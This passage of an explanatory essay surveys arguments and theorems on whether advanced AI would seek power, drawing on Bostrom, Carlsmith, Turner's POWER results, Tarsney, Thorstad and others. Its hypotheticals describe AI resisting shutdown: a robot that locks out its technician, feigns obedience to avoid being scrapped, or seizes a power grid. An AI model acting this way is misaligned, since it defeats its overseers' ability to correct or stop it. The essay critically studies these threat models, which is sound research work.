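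Bostrom thinks more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise which means would help them achieve their goals. This is close to true by definition, because he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is narrower than the ability to solve many kinds of problem. The claim that power is among the best means to most goals is empirical and could turn out to be false.

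### Three levels of foresight

Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but none has tried to stop anyone from switching it off. Skill at chess is evidently not the kind of intelligence that Omohundro's argument depends on.

The delivery robot from the four-ending example can show what kind it does need. Suppose its job is to take a parcel to room X, and the job stays the same while the robot's software improves.

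In the simplest version, the robot follows a rule, such as rolling towards the brightest light. If the junction is brighter than the cupboard, it goes to Hub and keeps three rooms within reach. But it would have gone into the cupboard if that had been brighter, so it has more options by luck and isn't seeking power.

Once the robot has a map and can plan a few moves ahead, it can see that no route leads from the cupboard to X, so it goes to Hub. If its battery is low and the map shows a charging point, it stops to charge. This is power-seeking in the mild sense, because the robot picks these actions for what they will allow it to do later. But its model includes the technician only as an obstacle to steer around. When he reaches for the switch, the robot does nothing about it, because its model doesn't predict that pressing the switch would stop the parcel from arriving.

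The third version of the robot is the first that seeks power over a person. It knows that people can switch it off and that it can influence whether they do. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the technician will switch it off before it reaches X, and that otherwise it always delivers the parcel on time. It could keep him out by locking the corridor door behind it, but working the lock would make the parcel late one time in ten. Locking the door raises its chance of delivering on time from 80 to 90 percent, so it locks the door.

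If the technician had a key and scrapped any robot that locked doors, locking the door might cut the robot's chance of success to 50 percent. The robot would then leave the door open and look obedient, even though its goal had not changed. Bostrom warns against relying on this obedience, since it would end as soon as disobeying gave the robot a better chance of success.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, draws similar lines with three conditions. A system does "agentic planning" if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, does this and a thermostat doesn't, but AlphaGo's model covers only the board. "Strategic awareness" requires a model broad enough to represent fairly accurately the effects of gaining or keeping power in the real world. To pass Carlsmith's test, a system must be able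 to answer questions about, for instance, the results of resisting shutdown roughly as accurately as a person could. It must also use that knowledge in making its plans.

His remaining condition, "advanced capability", means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It is worth worrying that a system with this capability could get power, whereas planning and strategic awareness explain why it might seek power in the first place. The third version of the delivery robot is strategically aware, at least about technicians, but it lacks the capability to threaten anyone outside the building.

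Carlsmith's distinctions also help answer an objection to Omohundro. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so it makes no sense to suppose that more computing power would lead the program to pursue the goal outside that space. This is right about ordinary chess programs, which are like the robot with the map. Searching a billion more positions won't give them any information about plugs. But Omohundro's robot has a model of the world that includes plugs and the people who pull them, so the objection doesn't apply to systems like it.

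### Where the chain breaks

The robot's goal was the same in all three versions, and only its knowledge and planning improved. This supports the intelligence-first explanation of how the robot came to try to control the technician. But without the goal of getting the parcel delivered, the robot would have had no reason to lock the door, even if it knew exactly how.

Carlsmith gives a useful example of knowledge without such a goal. Someone might ask a language model to continue a text that begins by announcing an excellent business plan. The model may produce one, full of sound advice on beating competitors, but it doesn't count as an agentic planner unless it chooses its words in order to promote some objective of its own. (Whether machines have final goals at all is a separate dispute.)

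The content of the goal matters too. A program whose only goal is to give its best answer to the present question gains nothing by still running tomorrow. *The Veto Variable* (2026) states this condition precisely for shutdown. If a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some period, then shutting it down before that period ends makes it achieve less of the goal, by definition. If the goal requires no continued operation, the agent doesn't have this reason to resist shutdown.

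An intelligent planner may recognize that power is useful and still not seek it if its goal is easy to achieve. If an agent can already get what it wants 99 times out of 100, extra power can raise its chance of success by at most one percentage point, which may not be worth the effort or the risk of conflict.

An agent can still have a use for more resources after it has achieved its goal. In Bostrom's example, an AI wants to make exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it can use more resources to check, and then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside and the AI has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

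The example depends heavily on the assumption that checking uses no resources. Say the AI is 99 percent sure, one check would make it 99.9 percent sure, and a second would make it 99.99 percent sure. If the resources used by each check are worth as much as 0.1 percentage points of certainty, the first check is worthwhile because it adds 0.9 points, but the second isn't because it adds only 0.09. Even a small use of resources can therefore keep an AI with a modest goal from checking endlessly, provided the designers make sure that the AI takes it into account.

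An agent may also have conflicting goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that survival can help with one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. A delivery robot that aimed both to deliver the parcel and to respect the technician's wishes might let him switch it off.

The intelligence-first view has a gap that corresponds to the one in the control-first view. Wissner-Gross's simulations had foresight built in. Omohundro and Bostrom take the final goal as given and explain only how an intelligent agent would derive power-seeking from it. This is reasonable for their purposes, since they want to know what would follow if someone built a capable machine with a goal. But a complete account would also have to explain where the goal came from.

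### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Bostrom considers goal preservation more fundamental than survival in a sense, because software that can copy itself has little reason to care about any one copy. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The rationality at issue is instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a person as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. This kind of rationality doesn't determine which ends she should have.

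*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* illustrates its argument with an example that a critic simplified in the LessWrong discussion of the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will stop wanting to paint it before the second. She paints all through the first day without pressing the button, and on the second day she leaves the wall half blue.

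On the first day she had the goal and worked on it. On the second day she did nothing for it, but by then she no longer had it. Southan and colleagues conclude that she was never irrational in the sense of failing to take a required means to a goal she had.

The argument is related to an older debate about what instrumental rationality requires. Suppose a student intends to pass an exam and believes she must revise to pass, but doesn't intend to revise. On the "wide-scope" view, rationality requires only that she remove the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to do this: intend to revise, give up on passing, or stop believing that revision is necessary. If giving up a goal is an acceptable way to be consistent, Marian may seem to have done nothing wrong. Critics of this view reply that the three ways aren't equally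 rational; talking oneself out of the belief looks like the worst.

In the LessWrong discussion, Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and is usually rational. He claims only that AIs would not be making an instrumental mistake if they dropped their goals, and does not predict that they will.

The obvious objection is that Marian made her mistake on the first day, when she decided not to press the button even though she still wanted a blue wall and knew there wouldn't be one unless she pressed it. Southan and colleagues reply that a goal is a special kind of means. It is normally irrational to ensure that you will lack a means you need later. But when the means you will lack is the goal itself, you fail to achieve it only after you have given it up, so you never fail at a goal you still have.

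The critic replies that someone is irrational when she fails to take a necessary step towards a goal she has, not when she fails to achieve it, and that pressing the button was a necessary step on the first day. This is the better argument. If Marian had thrown away her only tin of blue paint on the first day, we would call that a mistake on the first day, even though the wall wouldn't be left unfinished until the second. Judged by what she wanted on the first day, losing the goal does just as much harm as losing the paint.

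Whether an agent protects its current goal depends on how much of the future it judges by that goal. In the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, another commenter imagines an AI that can make ten paperclips in either of two ways, one of which would also change its goal to making cakes. If it considers only the next ten paperclips, it has no reason to prefer either way. If it counts all the paperclips it will ever make, it avoids the change, because an AI that wants cakes will stop making paperclips. Omohundro's chess robot would avoid such a change too, because it scores its whole future by the chess in it.

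Southan answers that the convergence thesis is supposed to cover every rational agent, including those that don't care what happens to a goal after they have dropped it. This objection is fair, and it limits the thesis to agents that judge the future by their present goals when it comes to goal preservation. Whether a given machine is such an agent has to be shown separately. The other drives don't depend on this dispute, because a robot that happens to keep its goal of playing chess still has to be switched on to play.

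## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples that power helps with most goals. A sceptic could answer that they had picked convenient examples, since a machine built to play chess obviously has to stay switched on. Turner and colleagues looked for a proof. They kept an agent's surroundings fixed, considered every goal it might have there, and worked out which actions are best for most of those goals. If keeping options open is best for most goals, people can have reason to worry about power-seeking machines without projecting human instincts onto them, as critics such as LeCun and Zador suspected they were doing.

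### States, actions and rewards

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In backgammon, for example, what can happen next depends on the position on the board, not on how the pieces got there.

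A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number, called its reward. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A higher γ means a more patient agent. An optimal policy earns the largest total discounted reward.

Turner and colleagues formalize a highly intelligent agent as one that follows an optimal policy. This standard is demanding because such an agent always makes the best choice available to it.

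The four-ending example is a Markov decision process with six states: Start, Hub and the four endings. Everything except the rewards is fixed, so it is easy to vary the goal and see where the agent goes.

### A formula for power

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

```
POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]
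```

Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V*(s, γ) is the discounted total that an optimal policy collects from s onwards. E means the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction at the front turns the total into a kind of average reward per step. Otherwise, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

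Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. An agent in Off stays there and collects R(Off) at every later step, for a discounted total of γ/(1−γ) times R(Off). The POWER formula multiplies this total by (1−γ)/γ, which leaves R(Off). The average of R(Off) is 1/2, so the POWER of Off is 1/2.

An agent at Hub goes to whichever of X, Y and Z has the highest reward, and stays there. After the same cancellation, the POWER of Hub is the average of the highest of three random numbers, which is 3/4. (Three random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into four gaps with the same average length, and there is one gap above the highest point.)

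For a very patient agent, Start has a POWER of 4/5, because all four endings are still within reach. The agent therefore loses power whichever way it goes, but it loses much less by going to Hub. Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. A student who has to drop a subject could seek power in this sense by dropping the least useful one.

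### Why most goals favour Hub

If an agent cares only about where it ends up and loses nothing by delay, it should go to Off only when Off has the highest value of the four endings. Each ending is equally likely to have the highest value, so Off is best for 1 in 4 random goals. For the other 3 in 4, the agent goes to Hub.

Impatience weakens the tendency. If the random reward at Hub also counts, the share of agents that go there is 1/2 + γ/4. The share is three quarters for perfectly patient agents, five eighths when γ is 0.5, and half for agents that look no further than their next step, so in this example agents without foresight don't favour Hub.

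The general proof doesn't require the values to be random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent whose goal values Off at 10, X at 6, Y at 3 and Z at 1 goes to Off. If we swap the values of Off and X, the agent goes to Hub instead. The same swap turns every goal that favours Off into one that favours Hub, and no two goals turn into the same one, so goals that favour Off can't be in the majority.

Swapping Off's value with Y's or Z's gives two more partners. Of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four endings, Off is best in 6 and an ending beyond Hub is best in the other 18.

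The swap works because the larger Hub side contains a copy of the Off side. We can relabel the states so that anything the agent could do on the Off side, it could also do on the Hub side. Turner and colleagues proved that at least half of the rearranged goals favour the larger side, and they suspected that a bigger difference in size would produce a stronger tendency. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that it does in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. For example, if a right turn opens up 500 times as many options as a left turn, at least 500 reward functions favour turning right for every one that favours turning left.

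Shutdown is the most important application. Designers often represent it as a state that the agent can't leave, like Off. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*. If Pac-Man turns left into a ghost, the game ends, but thousands of other outcomes are possible if he turns right. He should therefore turn right for most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

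The agents in this proof have no aversion to being off. In the four-ending example, Off is best for 1 goal in 4, and so is X. Most goals favor the other side of the choice because it has three endings and Off's side has only one.

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that the action leading to more of it is best for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, yet the first is best for only 1 goal in 3. For the other goals, the more powerful state is a detour. Similarly, a railway station offers a traveller more destinations than the bus stop outside her house, but if the bus goes to most of the places she might want to visit, the station is usually out of her way.

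Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The claim that such an AI would accumulate resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues also note that designers don't pick reward functions at random, although it may be hard to pick one that avoids power-seeking.

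### Agents that choose imperfectly

Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. Any decision procedure has some setting that directs its choices, such as the values it gives to the endings. The procedure is retargetable from Off to the endings beyond Hub if, whenever a setting makes Off more likely than those endings, we can rearrange that setting to make them more likely than Off.

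Suppose n different rearrangements do this, and they never turn two settings into the same one. Then at least n settings favour Hub for every one that favours Off, so the agent is at least as likely to go to Hub as to Off under at least n/(n+1) of the rearranged settings. The four-ending example has three such swaps, so the share is at least 3/4.

Many imperfect agents meet this condition. A "satisficer", for example, picks at random from the endings that are good enough. Suppose the values are 10, 6, 3 and 1, and anything above 5 is good enough. Off is one of the two good-enough endings in half of the 24 arrangements, and in those the satisficer picks Off half the time. In the other arrangements, the satisficer always goes to Hub. Overall, it goes to Hub 3 times in 4, just like the optimal agent.

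An agent that tries to get the lowest possible score also goes to Hub 3 times in 4, because Off is the worst ending in only a quarter of the arrangements. So does an agent that usually picks the better ending but sometimes makes a mistake. These agents all choose based only on the values, so if every arrangement of the values is equally common, no ending has an advantage and each agent reaches each ending a quarter of the time.

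So the tendency requires some competence, but not perfect intelligence. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. A robot that picks one of the four endings at random and goes there passes through Hub 3 times in 4, but it has to know which way to turn at Start. A robot that picks each move at random goes to Hub only half the time.

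The same is true in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early method for combining reinforcement learning with deep neural networks, never learned to leave the first room. No choice of rewards could make it seek anything outside, so it wasn't retargetable in the relevant sense. By contrast, a method that can explore nearby rooms might train an agent that values keys more than swords and stays by the key in the first room. Swapping the two values would then produce an agent that leaves to find a sword.

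Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since a useful method can train agents for many different tasks. In 2022 they thought that training an agent was not yet dangerous in this way, because agents couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues point out that some sequence of choices would lead you to buy a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery, because you don't know which ticket to buy. They therefore also define power relative to the best policy the agent knows about. Suppose X and Y have keypads on their doors and the delivery robot doesn't know the codes. Hub then gives it access only to Z, and is worth no more to it on average than Off. Once the robot learns the codes, Hub is worth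 3/4 again, although nothing in the building has changed. Learning can therefore increase an agent's power directly, as well as help it find more.

The result also depends on what the agent cares about. Say that Start has ten buttons, nine of which lead to Off and one to Hub. Most agents that care only about the endings still press the button that leads to Hub. But an agent whose random goal is about which button it presses has a 9 in 10 chance of wanting one that leads to Off. Turner and Tadepalli say their results are less worrying for this kind of agent, though they think it would also be less useful.

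### From rewards to trained systems

The theorems count reward functions, but a trained system's goal may not be its reward function. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli say they use the term "somewhat loosely" and cite Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. As they explain it, rewards during training adjust the network inside an agent and so affect its later behavior, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent will try to get reward in new situations. A dog that got biscuits for sitting may end up liking biscuits, liking its owner's approval, or simply sitting a lot.

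Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the same reservation in its prediction that trained policies will tend to seek power "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". This is a major condition, and the theorems don't establish when a trained system meets it.

Turner and Tadepalli suggest a way around the problem, which they label as speculation. Capable agents may develop goals of their own during training, and different rewards may produce different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change her priorities. The reward function would then influence where the agent ends up even if the agent never cared about reward. But even if different rewards do produce different goals, the swaps in the proof only work if changing the rewards changes the agent's choices in the right way.

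### Which kinds of power

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. He did not find a bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

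The bias towards having more choices later resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow doesn't think it leads to a general bias towards power over people. Thorstad reports two of Gallow's reasons. First, getting rid of humans might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with. Second, an agent biased towards keeping options available isn't necessarily biased towards making them as secure as possible.

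Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is a convergent goal. He uses a decision tree in which an agent makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, and only the final outcome matters, not rewards collected along the way. He assumes very little about the agent's goals. Any rearrangement of its values among the outcomes is equally likely, no range of possible values has zero probability, and the agent almost certainly cares about something.

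He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose a random agent has to choose between a position with more power and one with less. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the one with more power as the other, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it is practically certain to.

Which of these holds depends on what "more power" means. In the simplest sense, inclusion, one position gives more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other does, and more. For example, the robot might have to choose between a junction leading to X, Y and Z and a corridor leading only to X. If it likes Y or Z best, it chooses the junction. If it likes X best, it tosses a coin, since both routes lead there. A robot with random preferences therefore chooses the junction 5 times in 6, so convergence is strict but not absolute.

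A stronger meaning of power, which Tarsney calls interiority, gives absolute convergence. One position has more power than another in this sense if it improves on the other in every direction. For example, a robot with a failing battery might end up in room X, Y or Z with equal probability, whatever it tries to do. With a new battery, it would have a 90 percent chance of reaching whichever room it chose. Any robot that prefers one room to another would want the new battery.

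The trouble is that real choices are rarely this clean, because gaining one option usually means losing another. Hub and Off, for instance, have no endings in common. To compare cases like this, Tarsney uses permuted inclusion, which allows us to relabel the outcomes first, as in Turner and colleagues' swaps. This meaning guarantees only weak convergence. The random agents in the four-ending example do favour Hub by 3 to 1, but an extra option doesn't always attract anyone new. If it appeals only to agents that would have come anyway, the split can remain even. (Tarsney shows that strict convergence returns if the larger position contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one with room to spare in every direction.)

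Tarsney thinks inclusion gives some support to familiar claims about survival and information. An agent that stays alive could do nothing, with roughly the same result as dying. An agent that is given information could ignore it. In both cases it loses no options and probably gains some. But this holds only if the agent doesn't have to give up other options to get the new ones. A robot that has to fight the technician to stay on, for example, gives up the outcome in which it is switched off without a fight.

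He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will do. To see why, suppose the robot will end up in one of the four endings by chance, but it can first press one of two buttons. The Remove button lets it rule out one ending, which leaves a 1/3 chance of each of the others. The Boost button lets it raise the chance of one ending to 1/2, which leaves a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

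| Agent's goal | Expected value of Remove | Expected value of Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three endings are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one ending is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent presses Remove to avoid the one bad ending, while the hard-to-please agent presses Boost to improve its chance of the one good ending. We can't say which button gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, unless we know which kind of agent is more common. POWER assigns a number to each button only after we assume how the values are distributed. If they are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, both buttons are worth exactly 0.6 on average, and a small change to that assumption could favour either one.

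The problem largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that judges by outcomes can have no better position, whether it is easy or hard to please. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence would be more informative about an AI that could realistically take control of nearly everything than about one among many rivals of similar strength. For an AI with such rivals, seeking power could be risky and could mean giving up other things it values. Even an AI that could get near-absolute power might not try if it already expected to do very well without it.

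He adds that power isn't always a contest. If friends are ordering a pizza and will happily go along with whatever anyone suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way.

### Useful, pursued and catastrophic

Thorstad accepts that power is useful but thinks people are too quick to infer catastrophe from that. He separates the claim that power raises the chance of achieving a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue it. A third claim is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity needs this third claim, which is much harder to establish than the other two.

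An agent counts as seeking power if it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save whales. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. The theorems don't rule out an AI with similar scruples.

He also objects that Turner and colleagues mostly prove results about avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown would matter a great deal if an AI were already trying to take over, because people couldn't easily stop it. But the results don't show that an AI would try to take over in the first place.

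One of his thought experiments challenges the counting argument by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move around in Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, and by the same argument most reward functions favour going in. In the four-ending example, replacing Off with nine harmless endings would send 3 in 4 random agents away from Hub.

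Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues have a problem however they respond. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If agents would instead see that Dreamland's states are much alike, and value them about equally, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

The second response is surely closer to the truth, and a defender of the theorems can accept part of it. Different ways of using a planet's resources may matter to an AI in a way that different sheep don't. But the argument then depends on which differences real AI systems care about, and the theorems don't establish that.

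Thorstad's remaining objection is that swapping an agent's values shows little about which values it is likely to have. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he gives to those outcomes, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. If we added blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal, but he wouldn't be much more likely to become one. His values didn't come from his upbringing at random, and he argues that a sensible training process wouldn't give an AI random values either.

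This is a strong objection to treating the theorems as a forecast. Thorstad also suggests that a superintelligent AI, even with imperfect moral learning, should be able to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But an AI might understand that people would prefer it to shut down and still not care. If the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence alone won't give an AI the right goals, so we would need evidence about its training to be reassured.

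Tarsney's defence does not rebut most of Thorstad's criticism. He supports the claim that power is useful, and shows that rational agents with random goals would tend to choose certain kinds of power. But he does not argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he allows that they might predictably have goals that make them uninterested in power.

Thorstad and Tarsney differ more over what to make of the uncertainty. Thorstad wants a strong argument for a strong claim, particularly when governments are basing policy on it. Tarsney notes that even a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI would be more than enough to worry about. He would most like to know how likely an AI is to seek power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off. The answer depends partly on what the AI would have to do to get power and how bad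 that is by its own standards. Thorstad gives the example of a bank, which has plenty of money that he doesn't take because he would have to rob it.

### What the proofs leave open

All of these proofs start with an agent that already has a goal and a way of choosing. Power-seeking comes later in the proofs because it is the conclusion, which isn't evidence that it developed later in any real agent. A proof could just as well start with a preference for open futures, as Wissner-Gross's simulations did.

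The theorems also give less support to the intelligence-first view than they may seem to. On that view, a capable planner works out that power would help. But an optimal policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an agent can follow it without having worked anything out. A cat that always stays near an open door may be following a good policy for many purposes. The theorems would apply in the same way whether the cat had reasoned about doors, learned from being shut in, or inherited the habit.

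## Whether intelligence and power-seeking share one root

A cat by an open door benefits from the layout of the house, because more places lie beyond the door than on the near side of it. On the common-root view, which tailcalled set out on LessWrong in November 2022, facts like this explain both why power is useful and why anything can be generally intelligent, so neither power-seeking nor intelligence has to produce the other.

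### Shared subtasks

Planning a wedding and opening a restaurant both require finding a venue, keeping to a budget and getting suppliers to turn up on time. A person who has learned these skills can use them in either project and in many others. tailcalled thinks general intelligence is possible only because real problems share subtasks like these. If every problem needed its own method, getting better at one would never help with another.

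The "no-free-lunch" theorems describe what happens without this overlap. They imply that every problem-solving method does equally well when we average over all possible tasks. To illustrate this counterintuitive result, tailcalled gives the example of a test that asks for 2 + 2 and 3 × 2. A program that calculates the answers beats one that always writes 7 if the test rewards correct answers, but it loses on another possible test that takes away a point for each correct answer.

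| Program | Score if correct sums gain a point | Score if correct sums lose a point | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sums | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Always writes 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In real life, far more situations reward correct arithmetic than punish it. If nine tests in ten reward it, the program that does the sums averages 1.6 points and the one that doesn't still averages 0.

Gaining and keeping resources is a subtask of a great many problems. Money helps with a wedding or a restaurant, for example. tailcalled concludes that almost any highly capable system will be good at getting power.

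Suppose a delivery robot in the four-ending example takes parcels to X, Y and Z on different days. It needs to learn the way from Start to Hub only once. If builders replaced Hub with separate corridors from Start to each room, learning one route would no longer help with the others, and no first step would keep more rooms within reach than any other. Hub made the robot's knowledge reusable and also gave the robot a position of power.

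Many shared subtasks have little to do with money or control over people, though. tailcalled includes multiplying large matrices, which AI systems do constantly, and calls it instrumentally convergent in a more general sense. This is reasonable, but it means a system could reuse many methods across tasks without any of them being dangerous.

tailcalled also argues that people want AI to seek power, because shared subtasks are what make it useful. A program that can classify only one particular image is worthless, whereas one that can earn money by itself would be very valuable. The difficulty is in directing the power towards what people want. A commenter, leogao, agreed, and expected that most attempts to remove instrumental convergence from an advanced AI would remove its usefulness too.

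### Simplicity as the root

Another commenter, Logan Zoellner, thought general intelligence comes instead from preferring simple explanations. Our universe follows fairly simple patterns, so an agent with this preference will do well at many different things. He imagined a program that has to both win at Go and factor large numbers. The two tasks share no obvious subtasks, and on an idealised computer the program has no resources to acquire. Zoellner still expected the program to do better if it favoured simple explanations.

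tailcalled replied that Go is itself a large family of problems with shared parts. Every game starts from the same empty grid, and patterns such as the "ladder", a zigzag chase across the board, turn up in many different positions. The methods people use for Go are of little help with factoring, which is what the shared-subtasks account predicts. tailcalled also thought that a program could beat Zoellner's by checking which of the two tasks it had and then using a specialist method.

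The two explanations are probably compatible. Ladders recur in Go because the same few simple rules apply all over the board, so simplicity may be why problems share parts.

But Zoellner's example does weaken the link with power, because he fixed the computer in advance and his program could master both tasks without learning to acquire anything. tailcalled pointed out that both tasks benefit from more computing power, but that applies to real computers, not to the fixed one in Zoellner's example. Generality therefore brings skill at gaining power only when a system learns from tasks that involve gaining power, such as running a business, rather than tasks like factoring numbers on a fixed computer.

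### How much power a task needs

Erik Jenner accepted most of the post but objected that wanting some power-seeking doesn't mean wanting an unlimited amount. An AI that had to build working nanotechnology would need laboratories, computers and materials. If it searched for the plan most likely to succeed, it might also decide to kill everyone, so that nobody could interfere. The people who wanted the nanotechnology would much rather have an AI that let them switch it off, even if it were less likely to succeed.

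Suppose a normal research budget raises the chance of success from 5 to 90 percent, and seizing the national electricity grid would raise it to 92 percent. The budget provides nearly all the benefit, so an AI that stopped there would still be very useful. But a search that ranked plans only by their chance of success would select the plan that seizes the grid.

tailcalled replied that "limiting power-seeking" is a poor way to describe the aim, because people often want an AI to gain power. It would be better to work out which kinds to limit. An AI could build up a lot of resources and still be safe to correct, if it chose not to use them against the people in charge. This is a fair point about design, and it doesn't conflict with Jenner's main claim that a task can need some power without needing as much as possible.

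Being good at gaining power is also different from being inclined to seek it. The practice that made a locksmith good at her job also lets her open almost any front door in her town, but her neighbours don't worry that she will break in while they are on holiday. The shared-subtasks argument is mostly about ability. It is a reason to think that a generally intelligent machine could gain power if it tried, but not that it would try.

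Bostrom's convergence argument could explain why a machine would seek power, but only if the machine already has a goal. The common-root view therefore also requires that the training that makes a system capable makes it pursue goals.

### Reward as the source of intelligence

*Reward is enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, defends a bold version of this claim. It proposes that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as serving the single purpose of maximising reward.

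The main example in "Reward Is Enough" is a squirrel that acts to minimise its hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them and remember where they are. It also needs some social intelligence to bluff other squirrels about where the nuts are. A rich environment makes all these abilities useful for avoiding hunger, so the squirrel doesn't need a separate goal for each one.

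Silver and colleagues don't think the choice of reward matters much. Suppose an agent gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to understand the tides, persuade people to help, use vehicles, invent new technology and build a corporation. They list these as intelligent abilities, but persuading people and building a corporation are also ways to gain power. If they are right, a capable pebble collector would become more intelligent and more powerful partly by learning the same things.

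The best evidence in "Reward is Enough" is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. Earlier researchers had mostly worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned them together, and the same method applied to chess produced different skills, such as keeping the king safe.

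This shows that one goal can produce many skills within a game. Silver and colleagues only conjecture that powerful agents would develop general intelligence in an environment as rich as the natural world, and they don't guarantee how much experience this would take. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), a critic called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and said its supporters had asserted it without specific evidence.

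Their conclusion also depends partly on their definition of intelligence. They describe it as a flexible ability to achieve goals, and they argue that prediction isn't enough for it because a predictor has no principle for choosing actions. But if general intelligence is just the ability to solve many kinds of problem, a superb predictor might be highly intelligent without pursuing any goals. For example, an engineer could ask it which of two bridge designs will crack first and get an excellent answer.

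The most detailed published objection is that one number can't represent everything an intelligent agent has to care about. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that agents need several separate rewards. Silver and colleagues had suggested combining objectives in a weighted sum, but this rules out some sensible compromises.

Suppose a kitchen robot can work in one of three ways:

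| Way of working | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 |
| Timid | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

If the weights for speed and safety add up to 1, the balanced way always scores 4, and either the reckless or the timid way scores at least 5. So no choice of weights makes the robot work in the balanced way, even if its owner would like that best. A different formula, such as scoring each way by the lower of its two marks, would fix this case. But Vamplew and colleagues note that some priorities can't be put into a single number. One example is a rule that safety comes first and speed matters only when two options are exactly equally safe.

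They also think Silver and colleagues describe animals wrongly. Evolution selects for reproduction, but an animal has many objectives, such as food, water, company and the avoidance of pain. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and different biological systems deal with them. The body has several signals even for salt, including taste and the concentration of the blood.

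This is a good objection to a single goal, but most of the common-root view survives it. Vamplew and colleagues still think intelligence develops through the pursuit of rewards, and they accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation. The number of rewards may matter more for power-seeking than for intelligence. A squirrel that is full, tired and frightened has good reasons to stop collecting nuts, but an agent that cares only about pebbles has no competing need to make it stop.

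### Long tasks and wanting

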